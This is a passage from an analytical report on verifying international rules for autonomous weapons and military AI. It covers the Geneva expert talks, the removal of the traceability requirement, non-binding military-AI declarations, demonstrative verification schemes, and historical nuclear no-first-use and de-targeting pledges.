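Neither sealed records nor shared keys could work unless rival states agreed on them. The main military powers discuss rules for autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, the Group adopted a final report with a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. Its members agreed that people must exercise judgement and control over these weapons, but not on any way for one state to check whether another does so. The closest they came was a requirement in the July draft that a weapon's operation be traceable, which was not in the adopted report.

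### A forum where any state can refuse

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016, after several rounds of informal meetings. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. None of the principles deals with verifying another state's compliance.

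About every five years, the parties hold a Review Conference, which can add new protocols to the Convention. At the 2021 conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted new rules, and the parties sent the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes.

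Under that rule, any of the 128 parties can block a decision, so any deal is likely to be what the least willing state will accept, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). This makes verification especially hard to agree on, because the states whose weapons inspectors would most want to see can each block inspections. The rule's advantage is that a rival has more reason to care about a text that Russia, China and the United States have not blocked than about a stronger one that only their critics have signed.

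The Group's last mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held thirty days of formal meetings over three years and many informal ones. The parties' annual meetings contributed little. The one in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings.

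### How the Convention polices its existing rules

The Convention is a short framework, and its restrictions are in protocols on particular weapons. The protocol on mines, which the parties strengthened in 1996, has some of the most developed compliance rules. Each party must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under its control, including criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. The parties meet every year, report on matters such as legislation and mine clearance, and promise to consult one another about problems. Some states also wanted a mechanism to investigate alleged violations, but the negotiators could not agree on one.

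In 2006 the parties made the duty to consult apply to the whole Convention and created a pool of experts whom a state can ask about its own obligations. They did not give anyone the right to inspect a state.

However, mines are easier to check than software. The 1996 rules require an anti-personnel mine to give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron. At least nine in ten of those scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. An army that captures a few of its enemy's mines can test them without asking permission. No similar test of a captured drone can show whether a person ordered its previous attacks.

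States that thought the mine protocol was too weak left the consensus forum and wrote the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Its members must report their stockpiles every year, and a majority of them can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a member's territory. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Campaigners suggested the same route for autonomous weapons in 2021, according to Stern. That route would probably allow stronger checks, but only among states that had agreed to them.

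### What a rival could check in the December text

By its 18 December 2025 version, the Group's rolling text had become quite specific about what a state should do with its own weapons. A state should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks, and be able to deactivate the weapon in time. It should also counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, which is one cause of nominal approval. The table shows where the evidence for five of these measures would be found.

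| Measure in the December text | Where the evidence is | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the area, duration and number of attacks | The owner's orders | Where and when some attacks happened, but not the limits |
| Include a way to deactivate or destroy the weapon | The owner's designs | Perhaps the mechanism, in a captured weapon |
| Stop the system from significantly changing its own mission | The owner's software | Almost nothing |
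| Review new weapons for legality | The owner's lawyers | Whatever the owner chooses to share |
| Investigate incidents | The owner's investigators | The incident itself, if victims report it |

The limits on area and duration come closest to something a rival could use to show that a rule was broken. If the two-mode drone's owner had to declare that it would attack only within a certain ten-kilometre square, the victim of a strike twelve kilometres outside it could prove a breach with a map. But GGE on LAWS did not include a duty to declare the limits, so the owner can always reply that they were wider than its rival assumed.

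The measure on legal reviews is even less use to a rival. The drafters encouraged a "voluntary exchange of relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The exchange could teach a rival how the owner's lawyers conduct a review, but not what they concluded about this drone. It is a confidence-building measure, meant to reduce suspicion, and a state with something to hide can decline to take part.

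States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and others in war. The drafters did not specify who should receive the reports. The duty to investigate also covers fewer cases than a human-decision rule would. If a drone selects and destroys a tank by itself with no civilians nearby, its owner may see no sign of a violation and so have no reason to investigate, even though no person approved the attack.

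Another sentence, worded nearly the same as the mine protocol, obliges states to prevent and suppress violations by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. The drafters applied the Convention's usual approach, in which each state polices itself, to a weapon that is much harder for outsiders to test than a mine.

### How traceability disappeared

The December text did not contain the word "traceability". Paragraph 39(c) of the draft final report, which the Chair circulated on 7 July 2026, required the weapons to have "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC, an observer at the talks, wanted the Group to keep these requirements because they helped to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

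To engineers, traceability usually means that someone can reconstruct afterwards which data and steps led to a result. The traceability requirement would not have opened any state's files to its rivals, but states would have had to keep a decision record of each attack, showing who approved what, when, and on what information. A later treaty could then have asked states to seal those records, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed with their glass boxes. Seals would have been easier to argue for if every state already had to keep the records.

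Some delegations objected that the paragraph's terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. In the revised draft of 3 September, the Chair tried to save the paragraph by explaining what each term required, as he told delegations that day, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Another delegation had welcomed the terms for giving the text "greater legal consistency", according to a UN transcript from the same session.

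The Group adopted its report early on 5 September, although the official date is 4 September. All four terms had been removed, according to Human Rights Watch, which blamed "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate gave a similar account a week later, complaining that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

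A related requirement, that people can understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances, did survive. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the Chair listed it when he presented the report to the committee preparing the next Review Conference. A state can meet this requirement through testing and training before an attack, without keeping any record of the attack itself, which is the evidence a rival would want later.

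Other cuts made the elements harder to check. On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In the December version, states could keep only a minimum number of such weapons for training and countermeasures, and had to destroy the rest. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, so he left the subject for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

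Inspectors have traditionally counted factories, stockpiles and exports, so the deletion removed the part of the text closest to ordinary arms control. They could not have done much with that part as written, though, because whether a weapon "cannot comply" depends on how its software behaves, which isn't visible in a depot. The final report also does not mention design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, although that is the stage at which Gubrud and Altmann hoped to spot a forbidden weapon.

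The Chair also trimmed the accountability section, telling delegates that one paragraph now kept only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The remaining text characterises the weapons, sets some prohibitions, requires human judgement and control, and includes measures on risk and accountability. The Lieber Institute judged that the report does little more than restate existing humanitarian law. That leaves compliance arrangements roughly unchanged, since humanitarian law also depends largely on each state to investigate its own forces.

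### When a capability is a piece of software

Before the Group adopted the report, the Chair read into the record his understanding of paragraph 25, which describes the weapons. In his view, the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. This reading helps rivals because the owner of a drone that can operate remotely or autonomously cannot escape the duties in the text by promising that it bought the drone for remote use. According to the UN transcript of 4 September, the Chair added that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

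Capability is a clear test for a mine, but whether a drone is capable of attacking alone depends on what counts as part of the machine. If its autonomous mode is installed but the owner has disabled it in a menu, it presumably still is, because someone only has to change a setting. The answer is less clear if the owner has deleted the targeting program but keeps a copy on a laptop in the hangar. The camera, computer and missiles are still there, and reinstalling the program might take ten minutes.

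The Chair's explanation does not settle that case. If the drone still counts, so does almost any armed drone with a camera and a good enough processor, and the label is little guide to what a particular owner is doing. If it no longer counts, an owner can take its whole fleet out of the category before an inspection and put it back the same day. States could narrow the gap by agreeing that a drone counts if its owner could restore the autonomous mode within a set period, such as a week, but they would still need to know what software the owner has.

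Under the December text, states should review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. An update that switched a fleet of drones to autonomous mode would surely qualify. But the state that owns the weapon would carry out the review itself, and the text would not require it to tell anyone it had done so.

Showing that a drone belongs in the category also does not prove a breach, because the Group did not agree to ban these weapons as such. A rival that shows a drone can attack alone has established only that the drone's owner must ensure human judgement and control. The category itself may change. The Chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and Turkey stressed that it did not prejudge future understandings.

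### What states want, and what they have said about checking

At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that human control was important for compliance with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. If each state decides what its own promise requires, verification would be pointless, because no evidence would let a rival show that the promise was broken. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

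In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Good faith is a state of mind, so it is harder for an outsider to check than whether an operator is at a console. The proposal fits American policy, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

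Turkey, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2, accepted the report only on certain understandings. Its delegate said that the references to control created no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey held that a weapon could carry out functions by itself within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. Taken literally, its objection to sharing source code would not rule out sealed records, which need not contain any. But Turkey also opposed using the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and without one it is hard to see who would install the recording equipment.

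China welcomed the report and wanted the next mandate to rest on consensus. Its delegate did not explain what kind of control China favours. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* criticised this lack of transparency because it leaves unclear whether existing rules can prevent human oversight from weakening.

Austria's delegate argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, recommended that the draft's measures,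 such as those on legal reviews, become legal obligations.

A binding protocol would not necessarily be easier to verify. If it copied the mine protocol's compliance articles, each state would be legally required to review its own weapons and investigate its own attacks, but its rivals still would not see the reviews or the investigations.

The content of a rule can make more difference. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow the rest to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its reasons are humanitarian, since a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, but these rules would also be easier to check. An outsider can see that a drone hit a bus, and investigators who recover the drone's memory, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, may learn whether its software's target list includes people. Neither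 would need to know whether anyone had pressed a button. The owner could still claim that an operator had chosen the bus in remote mode, so the ban would work best if it covered any weapon whose software could recognise people as targets.

The Secretary-General had collected states' opinions two years earlier, in the UN's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Many stressed human control over the use of force, and some objected to any single standard for that control. The ways states listed to achieve it included procedures to ensure that weapons are "tested, evaluated, validated and verified". This is verification in the engineering sense, where the developer checks that a weapon meets its specification. The owner would do this for its own benefit. The list also included legal reviews, training, and weapons that are predictable, reliable and explainable. One suggested first step was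 to share good practices.

Several states also insisted that "nominal human input", meaning input that does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets, was not enough. That would exclude a button connected to nothing, but not clearly an operator who approves every target without looking, because her input does affect the attack: the missile does not launch until she presses the button. The states' test concerns how the weapon is wired, which an inspector could in principle examine, whereas the problem with the nominal approvals at Cigna and elsewhere was inattention.

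Some states wanted to leave out certain air and missile defence systems, which armies have used for decades. One reason was that their algorithms are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. That difference is also inside the software, so an outsider watching an interceptor launch can't tell a deterministic system from a probabilistic one.

### The November 2026 mandate

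Treaty supporters have won votes more easily in the UN General Assembly in New York than in Geneva, because the Assembly decides by majority. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that called on the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a new resolution. A News reported that the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and the vote could not give the experts in Geneva a new mandate.

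The Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that a majority of states supported a binding agreement, Russia and the United States opposed one, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The Group can recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

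The legal form of any agreement will affect what checking is possible. A protocol could contain at least the usual duties to consult and report, and perhaps more. A political declaration, like those that states have already made outside the Convention, could only invite states to do these things. The Group recommended its elements without prejudice to future discussions, so supporters of traceability can propose it again, and the states that opposed it can refuse again.

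Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from reviewing how the Convention's existing rules on weapons such as mines and incendiaries were working. Nakamitsu regretted this, especially because conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing. Under the existing rules, states rely heavily on one another's reports and on meetings like this one to raise doubts about compliance. If the new instrument is a protocol with the same procedures, any party could also delay discussion of a suspicious drone strike by disputing the agenda.

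## What do non-binding declarations on military AI achieve without verification?

While the Geneva talks went on, governments signed declarations on military AI elsewhere. A declaration is much easier to produce than a treaty because it creates no legal duty and states that dislike it can stay away. Supporters present these declarations as confidence-building measures, a category of voluntary steps that includes notice of military exercises and exchanges of information. Earlier measures of this kind worked best when a rival could compare what a state announced with what it did.

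### Forty-two days' notice

The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to announce major military activities and invite observers, according to Puscas in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Governments feared that an army might gather for an exercise and then attack. If every state announces its exercises, an unannounced gathering of tanks near a border becomes a warning sign.

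The Vienna Document, which European states, the United States and Canada first adopted in 1990, made announcing and observing military exercises routine. Under its 2011 version, a state announces an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invites observers if it involves 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Each state also accepts up to three inspections a year. Because the document is not a treaty, it shows that a voluntary agreement can include inspections if its members want them.

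States can still exploit the thresholds. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the number that would have required observers, and NATO governments believed the real number was far higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure could not prevent the war, but Russia's silence was useful evidence of how serious the threat was.

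States could also announce trials of a drone's autonomous mode and let observers watch. Although neighbours can count tanks, they cannot recognise such a trial from outside, so a state could fail to announce one with little risk of being noticed.

### What the declarations commit states to

Six declarations deal with human decisions or responsibility in some form. Only three of them concern a specific decision, the use of nuclear weapons.

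| Text | Commitment about people | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States (2022) | Human control of actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons | China, Russia |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | Training, so that people make informed judgements about using AI | China, Russia |
| The Hague summit (2023) | People stay responsible for decisions made with AI | Russia |
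| Seoul summit (2024) | Human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons | China, Russia |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Russia |
| A Coruña summit (2026) | National policies that keep people responsible | China, Russia, United States |

The United States presented its Political Declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. Steene and Jenks (2023) published the text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the declaration. The declaration's ten measures include legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None requires a person to approve individual attacks, so a state could field the two-mode drone in autonomous mode and still comply.

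Two provisions concern evidence. Developers should document military AI so that "relevant defense personnel" can audit it, but Steene and Jenks explained that this gives no one outside a state's own defence establishment a right to audit it. Endorsers also promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. The declaration sets no deadline or format, and each government judges what is appropriate, so a state can release nothing and say that nothing was suitable for release.

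By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers, and delegates from 60 countries had met at its first plenary, hosted by the State Department, to plan three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The process does not seem to have produced a collection of reports on what endorsers had done.

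The closest equivalent to such reports came in 2025, when the UN Secretary-General published states' opinions on military AI. Thirty-one member states contributed, compared with 73 for his report on autonomous weapons a year earlier (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The contributors described opportunities, risks and ideas for rules, but did not report on how they had kept their own promises.

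### Three summits, and fewer signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), the United States and China both endorsed the 2023 text from The Hague, the United States but not China endorsed the one from Seoul, and neither endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain. When the A Coruña summit ended, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed its text. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 states, still well below the more than 60 that had endorsed the Seoul text.

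Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said some governments hesitated to sign because they were unsure where US-European relations were heading. An analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributed China's refusal partly to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use". That objection has some merit whatever China's motives, because a promise to be responsible is too vague for a rival to identify a violation.

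The American refusal followed a change of policy in January 2026, when the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, published a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Washington did not have to give notice to the other endorsers of its own declaration or explain the change to them, as it might have had to when leaving a treaty.

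The 45 remaining endorsers include the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan, as well as Turkey, which exports armed drones, and Ukraine, which has reportedly tested autonomous ones in combat. But Ukraine could sign without stopping such tests, because the text calls for human responsibility and does not forbid autonomous operation. According to Dawn, the A Coruña text also encourages states to share information about their oversight only where this is consistent with national security. Rivals would therefore learn the least about the weapons that concern them most.

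### Who decides to launch

The statements on nuclear weapons are closer to true human-decision rules. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The United States put the same promise into the first version of its Political Declaration, but the ten measures in the November 2023 version do not include it. The text presented at Seoul in September 2024 had a similar clause, which was the main reason China refused to endorse that text, according to Just Security. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

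The 2022 promise covers more than the one from Lima. If warning software reports incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch, a person has made the decision, which satisfies the Lima wording. The 2022 wording also raises the question of whether people had checked the warning, because it informed her decision. A leader who relies on a false alarm may approve a launch that she would otherwise have refused.

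No foreign government can check either promise. Launch procedures are among a state's best-kept secrets, and a rival could not inspect the warning software without learning how to deceive it. The pledges may still be true, since leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. That self-interest is the reason to believe the pledges, and the signatures add little further assurance.

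In 2025 the UN Secretary-General asked all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use, as Bruun and colleagues noted. That year the General Assembly also adopted Resolution 80/23, which Mexico had brought, on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS, including Britain, France and the United States, which had made their own promise three years earlier. This does not show that the three had abandoned the policy, because a government may be willing to say that its own leaders will decide and still not want the Assembly to discuss how its nuclear forces work.

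### Incidents, channels and warning lights

Other proposals would give rivals more information than a general promise does. One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's ships and could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. The navies gave several days' notice of dangerous activities and met every year to review incidents. Neither navy had to inspect the other's ships, because each captain could see what the other was doing.

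Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might, for example, require uncrewed boats to stay a kilometre from foreign warships. A warship can measure that distance without knowing whether a person is steering the boat. The rule would reduce the danger from boats that act alone, but a boat could obey it while choosing its own targets.

Visible marking would show the operating mode itself. Ships already show two red lights at night when they cannot manoeuvre normally. An uncrewed boat could show a particular light, or send a radio signal, whenever it was in autonomous mode, so that nearby crews would know not to expect a human reply. But its owner could leave the light off to hide the autonomous mode, or switch it on during deliberate harassment to blame the software. Marking therefore suits peacetime, when both sides want to avoid accidents,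 but not battle, where no army would light up its drones.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Old crisis channels still reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), a United Nations report on a panel that advises the Secretary-General. The United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a conflict over a software fault, and Argüello (2026) argued that such cooperation needs shared interests more than trust.

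Named offices at both ends, regular test calls, and a first notice of a real incident would be better evidence that a channel works than an announcement. Even a working channel does not let one side check what the other tells it. Suppose an American autonomous boat rams a Chinese patrol ship, and Washington calls to say that the software failed and nobody gave an order. Beijing cannot tell whether this is true, because a government that had ordered the ramming would say the same thing. If the boat had kept sealed records, Washington could open those for that afternoon to prove that no person had decided. That would clear it of an intentional attack but might show that it had breached a human-decision rule.

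States could also exchange information about how they test and review weapons. The Advisory Board listed common testing standards among possible measures, and expected measures on emerging technology to remain non-binding in the near term. A rival would learn little from a description of the review process, but could learn more from figures. Endorsers might publish how many autonomous weapons they review and reject each year, and how often they waive a review. An American law passed in December 2024 already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress can question officials about those figures, so a public summary would be more credible than an ordinary diplomatic statement.

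### Opening a silo that a lottery picked

A state that wants its rivals to believe it can also design the checks itself. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, called this "demonstrative verification". The state makes a clear promise, publishes a procedure for showing that it has kept it, and relies on tools that anyone can use, such as commercial satellites. In their main example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100:

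1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos.
2. It writes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry.
3. One day before a date fixed in advance, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, picks two entries. The state reveals which silos they name.
4. A second random choice picks one of the two. The state opens that silo, and satellites photograph the inside.

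The state would repeat this every six months, and after ten years it would have shown the inside of only 20 silos. A state with 50 missiles too many could empty the extra silos before each date and refill them afterwards, but this would take 100 visible loading and unloading operations every six months.

Suppose instead that the state leaves the 50 extra missiles in place and fills the gaps in its list with the names of 50 loaded silos. Each demonstration then has a 25% chance of picking a loaded silo, and the chance that at least one of eight demonstrations does so is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. The one-day notice is a weakness, though, because the state might have time to empty the chosen silo. Patton and Podvig thought a day was too short to remove a missile, but they estimated that removing the warheads might take only several hours and removing the missile several more.

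The state could cheat more easily by listing 50 empty silos twice, so that every silo it opened really was empty. Drawing two entries is supposed to expose such duplicates, but only 50 of the 19,900 possible pairs would name the same silo, so a single demonstration would catch the cheating about once in 400 times. Patton and Podvig acknowledged that the chance was small. A zero-knowledge proof that all 200 hidden names were different would rule out duplicates without revealing the names.

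Patton and Podvig applied the idea to missiles, stored warheads and satellites, not to AI. Satellite images can show that a silo is empty but not that an operator approved a strike. A state could still adapt the procedure to its drones by publishing a hash of every strike record and letting a lottery choose which records it must show some months later. This would be Gubrud and Altmann's audit without a treaty organisation, and the state could start immediately without anyone's consent. It would have the same gaps as their audit, such as strikes missing from the log.

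Rivals may also reject a demonstration because the state being checked designed it. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés the 9M729 missile, which the United States said violated a treaty on medium-range missiles. The United States and its allies stayed away, arguing that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly. Similarly, displaying a drone in remote mode would not prove that it cannot operate autonomously. Demonstrations are more persuasive when what the state must show is chosen at random and outsiders can see the result.

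### Looking for changed behaviour

Voluntary promises have sometimes come with real changes. In 1991 and 1992 the American and Russian presidents made parallel pledges, with no provision for checks, to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships. Patton and Podvig were certain that the United States had done so, because its military planning and purchasing are open enough for outsiders to tell. They thought Russia had only probably done so, because its planning is less open.

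A comparable change is harder to find in military AI. The United States already had most of the measures in its declaration when it wrote it, so it had little to change. Steene and Jenks traced the paragraph on bias to existing Pentagon principles, and cited the reviews under the directive on autonomous weapons as an example of senior oversight. More states have since adopted national strategies on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), but they might have done so anyway. No endorser appears to have publicly cancelled or altered a weapon because of a declaration.

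Declarations can be useful even if rivals cannot see the changes they lead to. Horowitz and Kahn argued in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces are adopting AI faster than diplomats can regulate it, often under a patchwork of policies, and that they want to learn from one another how to use it safely. Such learning can work without verification because an army has its own reasons to test better, such as preventing its drones from attacking its own side. But an army that learns from others about requiring a person to approve each strike still has a military reason not to adopt the practice.

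Critics reply that voluntary texts cannot achieve what a treaty can. GIGA (2026), a Hamburg research institute, called them "clearly insufficient" because states face no enforceable consequences for ignoring them. Critics also accuse states of using them to avoid binding rules, and diplomatic positions offer some evidence for this. Puscas found that governments' statements about confidence-building measures tended to match what they already wanted from the Geneva talks. Supporters of a treaty insisted that such measures must not replace one, while other states treated them as a goal in themselves.

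Judging by the names Bruun and colleagues give, 22 of the 45 states on Spain's list had also joined a September 2025 statement that sought negotiations in Geneva on a new instrument. This is evidence against the accusation that declarations generally serve as a substitute for binding rules, since endorsers would then have been reluctant to ask for more. The evidence is only moderate because the statement left open whether the instrument should be legally binding. The accusation fits the United States better, since it promoted its own declaration while opposing a treaty. In December 2025, however, it also voted against three days of informal UN talks on military AI, which 167 states supported.

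## Did no-first-use and de-targeting pledges hold when no one could check them?

The declarations on military AI are only a few years old, but nuclear-armed states have made unverified promises about how they will use their weapons since 1964. These promises leave the weapons in place. No-first-use pledges concern a decision in a future war, while de-targeting pledges concern a setting inside the missile, which makes them the closest precedent for a promise to keep a drone in remote mode. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1964, and nobody has proved that a missile was secretly aimed at a country it was supposed to spare. But rivals would probably have seen the same thing even if a state had promised in bad faith.

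### Three promises not to fire first

A state with a no-first-use policy promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack (Chambers, Milne and colleagues, *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the US Congress). China made this promise when it tested its first bomb in 1964 and has never added an exception. The Soviet Union made it in a message to the United Nations in June 1982, with immediate effect (Brezhnev (1982), *Message from L.I. Brezhnev*). India followed in 1998, but in 2003 it reserved the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, and in 2019 its defence minister said the policy's future would depend on circumstances.

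Moscow gave up little by making its promise at the time. The Warsaw Pact had more troops than NATO and stood next to Western Europe, so it could hope to win without nuclear weapons. Washington kept the option of firing first for the same reasons, according to *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine* in Time.

The Soviet advantage disappeared with the Soviet Union. Russia's draft military doctrine of May 1992 abandoned the no-first-use promise, and the official version of November 1993 confirmed this, according to Blair's 1997 testimony to Congress, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*. Blair added that Russia now planned to make up for its weak army with nuclear weapons. The promise had lasted eleven years, while it suited Moscow's military position, but Russia at least dropped it openly, so its rivals knew.

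Brezhnev's promise did not change Western governments' plans. At a summit in Bonn five days earlier, NATO's leaders had promised to use no weapon of any kind except in response to attack, which left them free to answer a Soviet tank attack with nuclear weapons. Under NATO's strategy of "flexible response", adopted in 1967, the alliance would at first meet an attack at whatever level it came, as the US Secretary of State put it in *Address by Secretary of State Haig*, and could then escalate.

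Four former American officials, including Robert McNamara, did urge NATO that spring to study a no-first-use policy of its own. But they wanted the alliance to remain able to deter an attack in central Europe without nuclear weapons, according to a summary in the Reagan Library (2021). Their argument was about NATO's own forces and did not depend on believing Moscow.

### What the East German files showed

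After German reunification in 1990, West Germany's government took over the East German army's records. In 1992 its defence ministry published a study of Warsaw Pact war plans, which the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1992) reprinted. The plans were for an offensive through West Germany along five routes. Boll's *By Blood, Not Ballots* (1994) reports that between 78 and 90 tactical nuclear weapons were available to support the East German troops, and that planners had already picked targets deep in NATO's rear.

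Some of the exercises took place while the Soviet promise was in force. After one in 1983, the Pact's commander, Marshal Kulikov, said that such a war "forces us to use our entire arsenal". In the mid-1980s the exercises seemed to leave out nuclear weapons, but by 1988 nuclear warfare dominated training again. In 1989 officers practised devastating the region of Schleswig-Holstein with 76 simulated nuclear weapons. Soviet and East German forces simulated another nuclear attack on NATO in June 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

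This evidence shows that the army kept planning and practising for nuclear war, but it does not quite prove that the promise was false. No document Boll cites shows how Moscow would have approved a nuclear strike, and he inferred from the exercises that it would have given permission. A nuclear exercise could also assume that NATO had fired first. Boll wrote that the Pact planned "first and follow-on use", which might mean only an opening salvo and the ones after it.

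CIA analysts were less cautious. In a report published by the National Security Archive (2025), they called Soviet doctrine "preeminently concerned with first use" and strongly biased towards pre-emption, meaning striking first when the other side seems about to attack. Marshal Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, later told American researchers that the Soviet Union had never intended to fire first, according to The Black Vault. Both accounts could be partly true. A leader may sincerely plan never to start a nuclear war and still order a strike when he believes that enemy missiles are minutes from launch. If he were mistaken, the enemy would call that first use.

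This nearly mattered in November 1983, seventeen months after the promise. NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and a Soviet air army went on alert and prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that some Soviet forces seemed to have been getting ready to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise. The board also criticised American intelligence for assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as it did, that the United States was not going to start a war. Moscow could not tell whether American intentions were peaceful.

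### How to un-aim a missile

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that their countries would de-target their strategic missiles by 30 May. From then on, they declared, the two countries would not operate nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (*Moscow Declaration*, Public Papers of the Presidents (1994)). Britain and Russia agreed to do the same that February. China and Russia exchanged pledges on both targeting and first use in 1994, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting*. Russia had withdrawn its general no-first-use pledge in 1993.

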